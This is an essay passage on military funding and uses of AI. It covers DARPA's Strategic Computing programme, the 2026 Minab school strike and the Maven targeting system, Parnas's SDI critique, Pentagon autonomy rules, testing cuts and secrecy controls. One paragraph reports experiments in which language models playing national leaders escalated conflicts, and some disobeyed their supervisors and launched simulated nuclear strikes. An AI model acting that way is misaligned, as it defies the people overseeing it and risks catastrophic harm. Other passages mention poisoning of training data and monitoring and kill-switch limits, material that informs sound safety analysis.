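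DARPA treated its own historians in a similar way. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's book, argued with them for months over whether the manuscript needed its approval, and later withdrew its support. The official who cancelled the contract reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it. Roland and Shiman never got full access to DARPA's records, though they did not think anyone was hiding much. They filled many of the gaps with papers that former employees had kept in their attics and garages.

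### The three demonstrations

Clinton Kelly, a DARPA manager who had once funded a robot that could do backflips, helped to define the three applications.

The most ambitious was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would scout a battlefield without a crew. DARPA wanted it to travel more than 30 miles in one trip at up to almost 40 miles per hour. It would have to plan a route, recognise landmarks, avoid unexpected obstacles and report what it found. DARPA estimated that this would require a computer that could execute at least 10 billion instructions a second and fit in a box about four feet on each side. Conventional computers of the time executed 30 or 40 million a second.

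Kelly and a colleague asked experienced computer-vision researchers what they could achieve and by when. Kelly found the answers too cautious and, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised. The Army, the intended customer, saw no pressing need for a robotic vehicle and would not commit money to its early development.

The vehicle was one of the programme's biggest disappointments, at least in the short term. DARPA returned to the problem two decades later with its driving contests. But the project changed what vision researchers worked on. DARPA had funded them since the mid-1970s, and Richard Van Atta, who has written technical histories of the agency, says they had concentrated on developing a vocabulary for the subject. The vehicle was one of the first real tests of their methods outside the laboratory.

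The Pilot's Associate was to be a "virtual crew member" for the Air Force that would watch the aircraft's systems, assess threats, suggest tactics, revise the mission plan and take spoken commands. The design combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The system needed a computer about ten times as powerful as those available and small enough for a cockpit. It had to recognise about 50 words over the noise of the aircraft.

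Work began in 1986. DARPA provided $13.2 million for a team led by Lockheed and $8.8 million for one led by McDonnell Aircraft. Both companies offered to pay half the development costs because they hoped the work would help them win the contract for the Air Force's next fighter.

In March 1988 Lockheed's version flew a simulated mission. It dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new plan when the situation changed, advised the pilot on evasive action and released flares. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, but DARPA had expected this and was counting on faster machines. After another good demonstration in 1989, the Air Force hoped to have a system in aircraft within a few years.

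By about 1991 it was clear that this would not happen. The software could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres or predict where they would leave the aircraft. The expert systems also sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, because each had its own objective, and Lockheed's engineers had to invent a way for the software to infer what the pilot was trying to do. Two Air Force officers on the project, Sheila Banks and Carl Lizza, wrote that year that it had "often needed nonexistent technology". The project was meant to reveal such gaps, so they did not regard this as a failure. They named several for researchers to work on, including how to reason under uncertainty and how to check that an expert system was correct.

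Military goals also influenced research at other laboratories. With projects like the Pilot's Associate in mind, DARPA gave Texas Instruments $6 million to fit a processor for LISP, the main programming language of AI, on a single chip, on condition that the company spent the same amount on software research.

The third application, battle management, soon split into several projects. Two were for the Navy, one for fleet headquarters at Pearl Harbor and the other for use aboard ship. Both were meant to help commanders judge what enemy forces were doing, keep track of their own forces and generate options for strikes.

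DARPA's contractors set up the fleet system in a room near the headquarters and fed it the same data the headquarters received, but kept it separate so that it could not affect real operations. Experienced officers tried it and told the developers what was wrong. The first expert system arrived in June 1986, and by the end of August the team had shown it to the leaders of DARPA and the Navy. By 1987 it could cut some planning tasks from 15 hours to as little as 90 minutes, and the Navy was using it to monitor ships in the Pacific. The shipboard version impressed the Navy in fleet exercises and went on a six-month tour, although it still could not run in real time.

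This naval work influenced research on language. BBN and a Navy laboratory developed IRUS, a program that let staff ask the computer questions in ordinary English. It had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words and could handle the phrases that naval operations staff used. DARPA then paid Carnegie Mellon to combine results from several speech projects for use in later versions.

But Newell and others at Carnegie Mellon had been working on a forerunner of the shipboard system since the 1970s, and the university itself proposed continuing that work with Strategic Computing money. The Navy did not create the university's interest in the subject, but the military goal gave an existing project a larger budget and a demanding user.

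### DART and the end of the programme

The most famous claim for the value of directed AI research concerns DART, a program the military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies during the 1990–91 Gulf crisis and war. A National Research Council endnote quotes a 1994 report by the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, which paraphrases a former ARPA director as saying that DART had "justified ARPA's entire investment in artificial-intelligence technology".

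This is weak evidence for such a large claim. The remark is third-hand, originally from a former head of the agency and passed on by an association of people whose field the agency funded. The endnote gives no figures for the savings. DART does show that the military used AI in a major operation, but the claim covers three decades of spending, much of it on open-ended research that nobody had justified by its use in logistics.

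Elsewhere, Strategic Computing had less lasting effect than its backers had hoped. It drew private investment into expert systems and expensive computers built to run LISP. Cheaper workstations soon destroyed the market for those computers, and customers began to doubt how flexible expert systems were. Contractors struggled to meet the programme's most visible milestones. These failures helped shift the emphasis in advanced computing away from AI and towards problems such as weather prediction. Because the field had promised particular machines by particular dates, it was easier to judge than the laboratories of the 1960s had been, and it lost support when the machines were late.

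### Reading the Pentagon's calls for proposals

Widder and colleagues assembled 7,187 documents for their study of Pentagon funding calls from 2007 to 2023. They started with 46,175 documents from the government's public grants database, kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, and then dropped everything that was not a PDF.

They used three software tools. The first searched for documents by keyword, agency or date. The second grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon reissued year after year. The third was a topic model, which sorts passages into themes based on which words tend to occur together.

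Several calls for basic research give it a military purpose. The objectives in the 2024 call for the "blue sky" fellowships include new military capabilities and training students "for the defense workforce". In a call addressed to historically Black colleges, the Army requests basic research on laser sensing and notes that it could help aim artillery.

The authors also noticed a pattern they call "one small problem". In a call for research, the funder praises an existing technique, points out a limitation, and asks for work to overcome it in conditions that matter to the military. In a 2011 call on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, the limitation is that existing models describe "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. In a 2021 call, the funder praises the success of machine learning at chess and Go but doubts that the same methods suit "problems of practical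 interest". The authors think this pattern sustains funding, because each round ends with a new problem to research.

However, almost anyone proposing research has to explain what existing methods cannot do. Heilmeier asked for this in his first question, and a medical charity's call for proposals would probably be similar, so the pattern is better evidence of how funders write than of anything specific to the military.

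The DARPA calls are stronger evidence. The authors searched for DARPA documents that mention AI, found 101 from 2010 to 2023, and read those that referred to battlefield use. In a 2010 call for its Mind's Eye programme, DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that an unmanned ground vehicle could carry. The camera was meant to recognise actions such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, learn what was normal for a place and send an alert when something unusual happened. A diagram shows the system predicting that a boy who walks up to a soldier with an object will hand it over, but the authors point out that in a real conflict the soldier might shoot the boy.

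In a programme like this, the military goal determines which actions the software has to recognise and what counts as success. A vision researcher who won the contract would spend years on checkpoints and patrols, even if the same methods could later help a care-home camera detect a fall. These calls were chosen because they mentioned the battlefield, so they cannot show how common such programmes are.

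Military language in a call for proposals may also reflect what an official needs to tell a superior more than what a professor will do with the money. Since the Mansfield Amendment, officials have had to show that the research they fund is relevant to the military, and those who spoke to GAO in 1970 knew that the right phrases could easily show this. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts the Pentagon awarded would deepen their work. Such a study could compare each call with the papers that came out of it, and with earlier papers by the same researchers, to see whether the researchers had changed direction.

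Defenders of directed funding could accept much of this and still argue that a real customer is good for research. A system's intended users can tell its developers that it does not work, which colleagues in the same field may be slow to notice or reluctant to say. The best evidence for this is the fleet system at Pearl Harbor, which improved quickly because officers tried it on real data every day. The land vehicle lacked that advantage because DARPA had set the requirements for an Army that had not asked for it. Military goals seem to have disciplined research best when the customer wanted the product and the technology was nearly ready.

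Officers at Pearl Harbor could judge whether the software planned faster than their staff, but their tests could not address the critics' concern about whether a university should help to plan strikes. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" gives scientists "moral wiggle room" to avoid that question. Directed programmes made the military purpose harder to overlook because they wrote it into their targets. But they did not give anyone the job of objecting to it, and none of Heilmeier's six questions was about who might be harmed if a project succeeded.

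## What "safe" means to a military customer

An engineer who calls a weapon safe usually means that it will not hurt anyone by accident. An officer who has to depend on it in battle cares first about whether it will work. AI companies often call a model safe if it declines to help people do harm. A military buyer and a developer can therefore agree that a model must be safe but want different things from it.

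These three meanings (reliability, accident prevention and refusal) often go together. Flight software that crashes is unreliable and may also kill the pilot. The meanings conflict when a safeguard takes time or adds a part that can fail. The designers of a nuclear warhead want it always to explode on a valid order and never otherwise, but any lock they add to prevent accidents could jam and stop the warhead from exploding when validly ordered.

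Refusal conflicts more obviously with reliability. A model trained to refuse requests about killing people will refuse some from officers with lawful orders, who will see this as a malfunction. This is presumably why military contracts now address the refusal rate, the share of requests a model declines.

Refusal can also make accidents harder to prevent. For example, a model that refuses everything to do with targeting won't help a planner compare old and new satellite photographs of a target to see whether civilians have moved in.

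### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg. They said military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and the Maven Smart System then included it among the recommended targets.

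Maven did well on reliability, at least by the standard of a commander who needs speed, because it cut the time needed to prepare a list of proposed targets from hours to minutes. It did badly at preventing accidents because it passed on an old mistake to people who were inclined to believe it. According to Bloomberg's sources, some staff at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, trusted its recommendations too much.

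Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people with outdated information rather than AI. Public sources showed a school on the base, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person made the final decision.

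These accounts are compatible. A wrong record misleads both people and programs, and Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered the attack. But faster work leaves less time for someone to look at a new photograph. The military's civilian-harm specialists, who might have looked, did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. NPR also reported that Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, and that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth drastically scaled it back soon after he took office in 2025 (Michigan Public, 2026). Shortly after the war began, Hegseth said that "stupid rules of engagement" interfere with winning.

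Maven's share of the blame is still uncertain. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators had provisionally found the United States responsible, possibly because of outdated targeting data. Lawmakers told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that an outside officer submitted a first version of the full report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 23 October.

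Maven's reliability depends on what one measures, because a system can be very fast and still be wrong more often than the people it helps. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Air Force Times, indicate that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its rate fell below 30 per cent. The software may have improved since then.

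The usual answer to such errors is to have a person approve every strike. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that this may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes approving an attack in 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. He authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers.

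Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them in close ground combat, because they compute probabilities and cannot judge intent. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him that day. His story also shows that a careful person can approve the wrong target when all the information points to it, and a faster system would not prevent that mistake.

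### Parnas and the missile-defence computers

In the 1980s, computer scientists and the Pentagon argued in public over whether software could be reliable enough for a weapon that nobody could test. In 1983, President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon set up the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which the press nicknamed "Star Wars", and asked nine scientists to advise on the computers that would manage the battle. The job paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985).

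One of the nine, David Parnas, resigned on 28 June 1985. He did not oppose military work; he had consulted for the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972 and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft. He explained his reasons in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

He begins with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous mathematics describes a bridge well because a slightly heavier lorry bends it only slightly more. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, and a small change in its input can lead to one that nobody has examined. Engineers can test a simple circuit in every state, but not a large program, so companies release software with errors and correct them as users run into them.

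Parnas thought missile defence ruled out this way of working:

- The software would have to tell warheads from decoys without anyone knowing beforehand what either would look like. It would run on a network that the enemy was trying to break.
- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions. The military flight-tests even minor changes to aircraft software in conditions close to battle, and errors still turn up in combat.
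- Nobody could repair it in time. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of the trucks that carried the computers. A missile war might be over in about an hour.
- Designs that keep working after partial failures had succeeded only where the failures were predictable and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did little harm.

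He also rejected the proposed remedies. Mathematicians could prove a program correct, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also needs an exact specification, which nobody could write for SDI. Better programming methods helped less than he had hoped. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rebuild one of its programs with the best academic methods as a demonstration. He expected this to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985.

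Parnas trusted AI least of all. He found the rules in expert systems "inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate". Programmers added a new rule whenever the old ones failed, and nobody could predict how the resulting software would behave. The Pilot's Associate, a cockpit assistant that DARPA began the next year, had a similar problem when its expert systems gave conflicting advice.

In his last essay, Parnas argued that military funding of software research was inefficient and ineffective. He was replying to people who said SDI deserved its money even if the defence never worked, because it would pay for good research. In December he told a congressional committee that SDI's software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure, as Gordon reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan* (1985).

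Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility took up the same argument. Researchers founded the group in California in the early 1980s because they feared that a computer error could start a nuclear war. Lucy Suchman, a member who co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* four decades later, helped write a critique of DARPA's Strategic Computing plan. In autumn 1985 the group's newsletter reported on a debate at MIT between four prominent computer scientists, which Jacky describes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

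Other members of Parnas's panel thought he had given up too soon. They told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, that nobody had fully developed the concept yet and that the panel existed to find problems and try to solve them. The panel, by then known as the Eastport Study Group (1986), concluded that the computing and software could be handled with technology that could be developed within several years. It wanted battle stations that coordinated only loosely, so that engineers could test them separately and the failure of one would not disable the others.

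The two sides partly applied different standards. Parnas asked whether anyone could be highly confident that the system would work the first time, as Reagan's promise required. A defence that stopped half the warheads would fail that test, but it might still make an attacker hesitate. The United States never built the system, so experience did not settle the question.

The panel's job was to identify the problems that had to be solved, so a member who decided that they had no solution could only leave. The Los Angeles Times called the resignation the first known by a scientist hired by the SDI office.

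### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, deals with accidents. Engineers list a system's hazards and rate each one by the severity and likelihood of harm. They try to design hazards out before relying on warnings or training. An official must then accept any remaining risk, and larger risks require a more senior official.

The standard defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage. The definition has to exclude deliberate harm to an enemy, because weapons are meant to cause it. It is less clear whether a strike on the wrong building counts as a mishap, because the missile does what its operators intended but kills people they did not mean to kill.

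Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, addresses that risk more directly. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, and the Pentagon last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The original version, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". It aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", whether from human error, bad code or an enemy's cyberattack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version, also covers weapons with only some autonomous functions.

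Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon once before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. Breaking Defense notes that the deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need". Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that shoot down missiles heading for a crewed ship or base.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw its 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other reporters. It also does not require a person to approve each target. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A developer that wants to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons,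 as Anthropic did, therefore cannot rely on the directive.

There is a case for this flexibility. A ship's crew cannot approve every shot at a dozen incoming missiles, and a rule that suits a drone over a city would work poorly for a torpedo in open sea. But outsiders cannot easily tell how strictly officials use their discretion. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

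Software like Maven, which recommends targets to people, does not fit the definition easily. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Under that approach, officials might have to review the software that builds a target list as well as the missile.

The Pentagon also adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. None of them requires a system to refuse an order. "Reliable" means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses and that the military tests its safety within them. A general-purpose model does not have well-defined uses, so the military has to define and test them one at a time. "Governable" means that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

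The 2023 directive includes the text of the principles, so they apply to autonomous weapons while that version is in force. It may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards to keep pace with AI. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a January order that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models had already implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

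Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the June order, worried that a rapid update would compress testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favoured tighter definitions instead of a rewrite, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The 90 days ran out in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since, which would leave the 2023 text in force.

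### Testing after the 2025 staff cuts

Rules like these depend on someone checking that a system does what its makers claim. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to have people outside the armed services' buying programmes check weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size. He argued that much of its work was redundant and not required by law, and expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year.

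Two months later the Pentagon announced its agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks* reports that its journalist asked how officials had vetted the models. A defence official replied that the department would assess risks and opportunities during prototyping and was "exercising risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle", but would not elaborate.

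That answer is reasonable but incomplete. A prototype contract lets the Pentagon find out whether something works, and the Pentagon cannot test a model for military tasks without access to it. Shanahan, the first head of the AI centre the Pentagon set up in 2018, was happy for people to experiment, but he wanted the official to mention testing and promise to work closely with the companies on it. Before anyone used the models in operations, he said, the government would need the companies' test results and the ability to run its own tests.

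Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had handed over their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. With the weights, the government could do much more than query a finished product. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights. It also said it conducts "rigorous safety testing" and that its models did best on public rankings for resisting manipulation. Google, OpenAI and xAI did not respond.

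Public evidence from 2026 does not suggest that testing has caught up. The Pentagon's plan for responsible AI was still far from complete when GAO audited it that April. In March, Senator Mark Warner and five colleagues wrote to several AI companies that the Pentagon's January AI strategy was "conspicuously silent" on governance and disregarded safeguards for testing (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked the companies what tests they had run for autonomous warfare and whether staff with security clearances could report misuse to supervisors who lack them.

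### The safety research DARPA paid for

DARPA has paid for a good deal of research on making AI dependable. Everett's *A Protean Technology*, an account from about 2018 of the agency's AI work, describes a programme called Explainable AI. A neural network stores what it has learned in thousands of numerical weights, so it cannot give a meaningful reason for its answer. The programme looked for designs that could explain their decisions in understandable terms, so that users would know how much to trust them. Staff who trust a list of targets too much need this kind of help.

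DARPA also wanted AI that an enemy could not easily fool, and in 2019 it started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. Everett notes that a tiny change to a picture of a panda can make a network label it a monkey, and that people can corrupt the data used to train a system. This matters to an army because an opponent might disguise a tank with a pattern that means nothing to a human eye.

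A third programme, Assured Autonomy, funded research into ways to show that vehicles with learned components stay within safe limits. Researchers combined mathematical proofs with software that monitors a vehicle while it runs. Monitoring partly answers Parnas's objection because it does not depend on proving everything beforehand. Someone must still specify what counts as safe, which is easier for a vehicle that must stay on a runway than for software that suggests whom to attack.

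These programmes dealt with reliability and accidents, not with when a system should decline a task. DARPA came closer to that question in 2024 with a programme called ASIMOV, which set out to measure how ethically difficult a military use is and how well an autonomous system handles that difficulty. But the standard was the military's own values. Companies did most of the work on training models to refuse harmful requests, for products that anyone could use.

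In 2018 language models could barely follow instructions, so hardly anyone was studying when they should refuse, and this gap does not show that DARPA avoided the subject. It does mean that military money built up expertise in some kinds of safety and much less in others. Everett also hoped to automate the slow approval of software for aircraft and weapons, which he thought would put "safer technologies" into use faster. In that case, safety research would help the military field systems sooner.

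### Does military work raise the standard or lower it?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, thinks that national security has become a reason to accept lower standards. In aviation or nuclear power, people first settle how much risk is acceptable, and builders must then show that their system stays below that level. Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vaguer ones of their own, a change they call "safety revisionism". Talk of an arms race makes the vaguer methods look acceptable, because it makes delay seem more dangerous than failure.

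Khlaaf applied this argument to the July 2025 agreements in comments to DefenseScoop. She said that proper testing usually takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards, and that the public results suggested the models would not meet the usual thresholds for critical military systems. She considers commercial models riskier than ones built for the military because outsiders can plant false material in the web pages used to train them, and because models fine-tuned on secret data may leak it in their answers.

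Khlaaf also pointed to xAI's Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after the company changed Grok's standing instructions. To her, this showed that a company or an adversary could alter the answers a military system gives its users. She also worries about using AI for office work that looks harmless, because small errors in summaries can end up in intelligence and then affect decisions about whom to attack.

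The opposite argument is that the armed forces could teach software companies a lot about safety. Some of the evidence comes from Parnas, even though he was criticizing a military project. By his account, even minor changes to military aircraft software required ground and flight tests. He noted separately that software often comes with a disclaimer of warranty, while most other products carry a warranty. The rules for nuclear weapons are stricter still. Since 1968 the United States has required designers to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Few software companies, if any, seem to hold their products to a numerical limit like that. On this view, a developer that had to satisfy military testers would become more careful, and its civilian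 customers would benefit too.

Khlaaf accepts much of this. She told DefenseScoop that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems, but that the Pentagon is exempting commercial AI from it. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the military applies its own standards to frontier models, and what it has made public since 2025 favors her side. It may be testing more thoroughly in secret, but then the developers' other customers would learn little from the results.

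Applying the old standards would be difficult even with a full staff of testers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check by physical measurement. Under one treaty, inspectors distinguished a banned missile from a permitted lookalike by measuring the neutrons it emitted. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a neural network will behave dangerously.

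Fujimoto and Benz also describe experiments in which language models played national leaders. In one from 2024, all five models tended to escalate conflicts, sometimes suddenly. In another from 2025, some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These were older models in invented scenarios, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would do this. But the rules for warheads never had to cover this kind of failure, since a warhead does not choose how to respond to a crisis.

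The military also has a stronger incentive to prevent some accidents than others. A crash or a warhead fire threatens its own people and equipment, so commanders have good reason to be strict about both. A wrong entry on a target list mostly endangers foreigners, who have no say in how the Pentagon tests its software. A developer that learned its safety habits from the military might become very good at preventing malfunctions while paying less attention to who gets hurt when the system works as intended.

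## How secrecy changes what developers can publish, see and discuss

Military work restricts what a developer's staff and outsiders can learn through four legal controls: classification, security clearances, publication review and export control. Staff can't fix, and outsiders can't criticise, problems they don't know about.

Suppose an engineer finds that a model mistakes field hospitals for barracks in aerial photographs. If the photographs are public, the engineer can publish the error rate and the method, and others can repeat the test. If the engineer found the error while working for the military, what the engineer can share depends on which restrictions apply.

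### How the four controls work

Under a 2009 executive order, officials can classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could harm national security. They label it "Confidential" if they expect damage, "Secret" if they expect serious damage and "Top Secret" if they expect exceptionally grave damage. They may not classify information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment, but few outsiders can check. An engineer who finds an error while testing a system on classified photographs can report it to the customer and to colleagues with clearances. Publishing it could lead to prosecution, and nobody outside can repeat the test without the photographs.

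A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified material. The government looks into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and conduct, and the applicant signs a secrecy agreement that still applies after the job ends. Even people with a clearance may see only what their work requires. An engineer on a classified project cannot ask the company's best vision researcher for a second opinion if that researcher has no clearance. American AI companies employ many foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance.

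Under publication review, people who have had access must usually show the government what they write about the work before they publish it. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take the profits from a book by Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had skipped this step, even though the government did not argue in the case that the book revealed secrets. A common clause in Pentagon procurement contracts also requires companies to ask permission before they release unclassified information about the work, unless it counts as fundamental research. A reviewer might clear the engineer's paper but remove the example images, and readers would then be unable to check the error rate.

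Export controls can restrict unclassified technology. Showing controlled technical data to a foreign colleague in California can count as an export. Published research is mostly exempt, so these rules matter most before publication, when researchers need to discuss and check a result.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on finished AI models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a letter of 12 June that required Anthropic to get a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone else. According to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the department lifted the controls after the company added safeguards. The government does not publish such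 letters. It had used them fairly regularly for semiconductors, but Just Security called this one's breadth unprecedented. While it was in force, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let a foreign safety researcher on its staff keep testing the models that worried the government.

Under these controls, an engineer who thinks managers are ignoring the hospital problem can still go to the Pentagon's inspector general or a member of Congress, and federal law protects defence contractors' staff who do so. But the engineer can't take classified details to a newspaper or an academic conference, where someone might recognise the same flaw in a civilian product.

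### MIT and Stanford give up their weapons laboratories

In the late 1960s, students and some professors objected to weapons research at their universities, much of it secret. At MIT, their main target was the Instrumentation Laboratory, whose engineers had designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. On 4 March 1969, researchers at MIT stopped work for a day to discuss the misuse of science. After larger protests that November, MIT announced in 1970 that it would give up the laboratory, which became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in 1973. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did classified work.

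At Stanford, protesters occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory for nine days in April 1969 because it did classified research on electronic warfare. The university decided to end secret research on campus, and its trustees cut ties with the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which became independent in 1970. Many of the protesters had wanted Stanford to keep SRI and control what it worked on.

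Their worry was reasonable, because although the separations made the two campuses more open, the secret research continued elsewhere, and professors and students lost what influence they had over it. Draper's engineers kept designing missile guidance. SRI took its AI centre with it, including the group that built the robot Shakey. The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford did mostly unclassified work, so they stayed with their universities and kept their ARPA money. In effect, the universities had sorted research by whether it was secret, and paid less attention to who funded it or what it was for.

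### The dispute over cryptography

That rule did not help when academics independently discovered things the government wanted to keep secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. This alarmed some people at the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that makes and breaks codes.

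In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer, writing as a private member, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that publishing cryptography research might break export law. At a conference that October, Stanford professor Martin Hellman presented two papers that his students would normally have given, because Stanford's lawyer had advised that the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

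In 1978 the US government put a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, which barred him from discussing his invention. It withdrew the order within months, after his university protested. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of the widely used RSA cipher, that it would not pay for the cryptographic part of his proposal because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman did not want the NSA's money because he feared the agency would then control what he could publish.

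The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, argued that foreign governments could learn from open research how to protect messages that the United States needed to read. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed a compromise, with one member, Davida, dissenting. Researchers could send papers to the agency before publication, and the agency could request but not require changes.

The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government adopted for civilian use in 1977, gives both sides some support. IBM designed it with advice from the NSA and would not explain parts of the design, so outsiders suspected a hidden weakness. IBM had actually chosen those parts to resist a powerful attack that academics discovered only around 1990, and had kept this quiet after discussions with the NSA. But the NSA had also persuaded IBM that a short key was enough. Diffie and Hellman warned in 1977 that a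 $20 million machine could try every key in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in 56 hours.

Secrecy had protected users against one attack, and outside critics had been right about another. Because nobody explained either decision at the time, users could not tell which secret was protecting them.

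### Directive 189

The argument widened in the early 1980s, when officials worried that American science was reaching the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities accounted for very little of the leakage. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in September 1985, mostly followed the panel's approach. It defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Under the directive, classification is the proper way to restrict such research when the government has funded it. Later administrations reaffirmed this policy.

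Under the directive, a professor with a Pentagon grant can normally publish unless officials have classified the project. The directive has an exception for restrictions that Congress writes into law, so some export controls can still apply.

The directive does much less for a frontier developer. Its definition excludes proprietary research and product development, which make up most of such a company's work. The directive also restrains only the government, so it doesn't require companies to publish.

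### What a developer can see on a classified network

The developer of a commercial model can normally record requests, run classifiers (smaller programs that flag dangerous requests) and suspend a customer who breaks the rules. On a classified network the developer loses these powers unless the contract provides a substitute.

In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, and no "kill switch" to shut them down. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that, according to the company, the Pentagon can test the models before deploying them. Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was fighting the Pentagon's claim that the company was a supply-chain risk. But it was also admitting that it had to trust the Pentagon to follow its usage policy.

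OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which the models run only in the cloud and OpenAI operates its own safety software there, including classifiers it can update. Engineers and safety researchers with clearances stay "in the loop". OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons.

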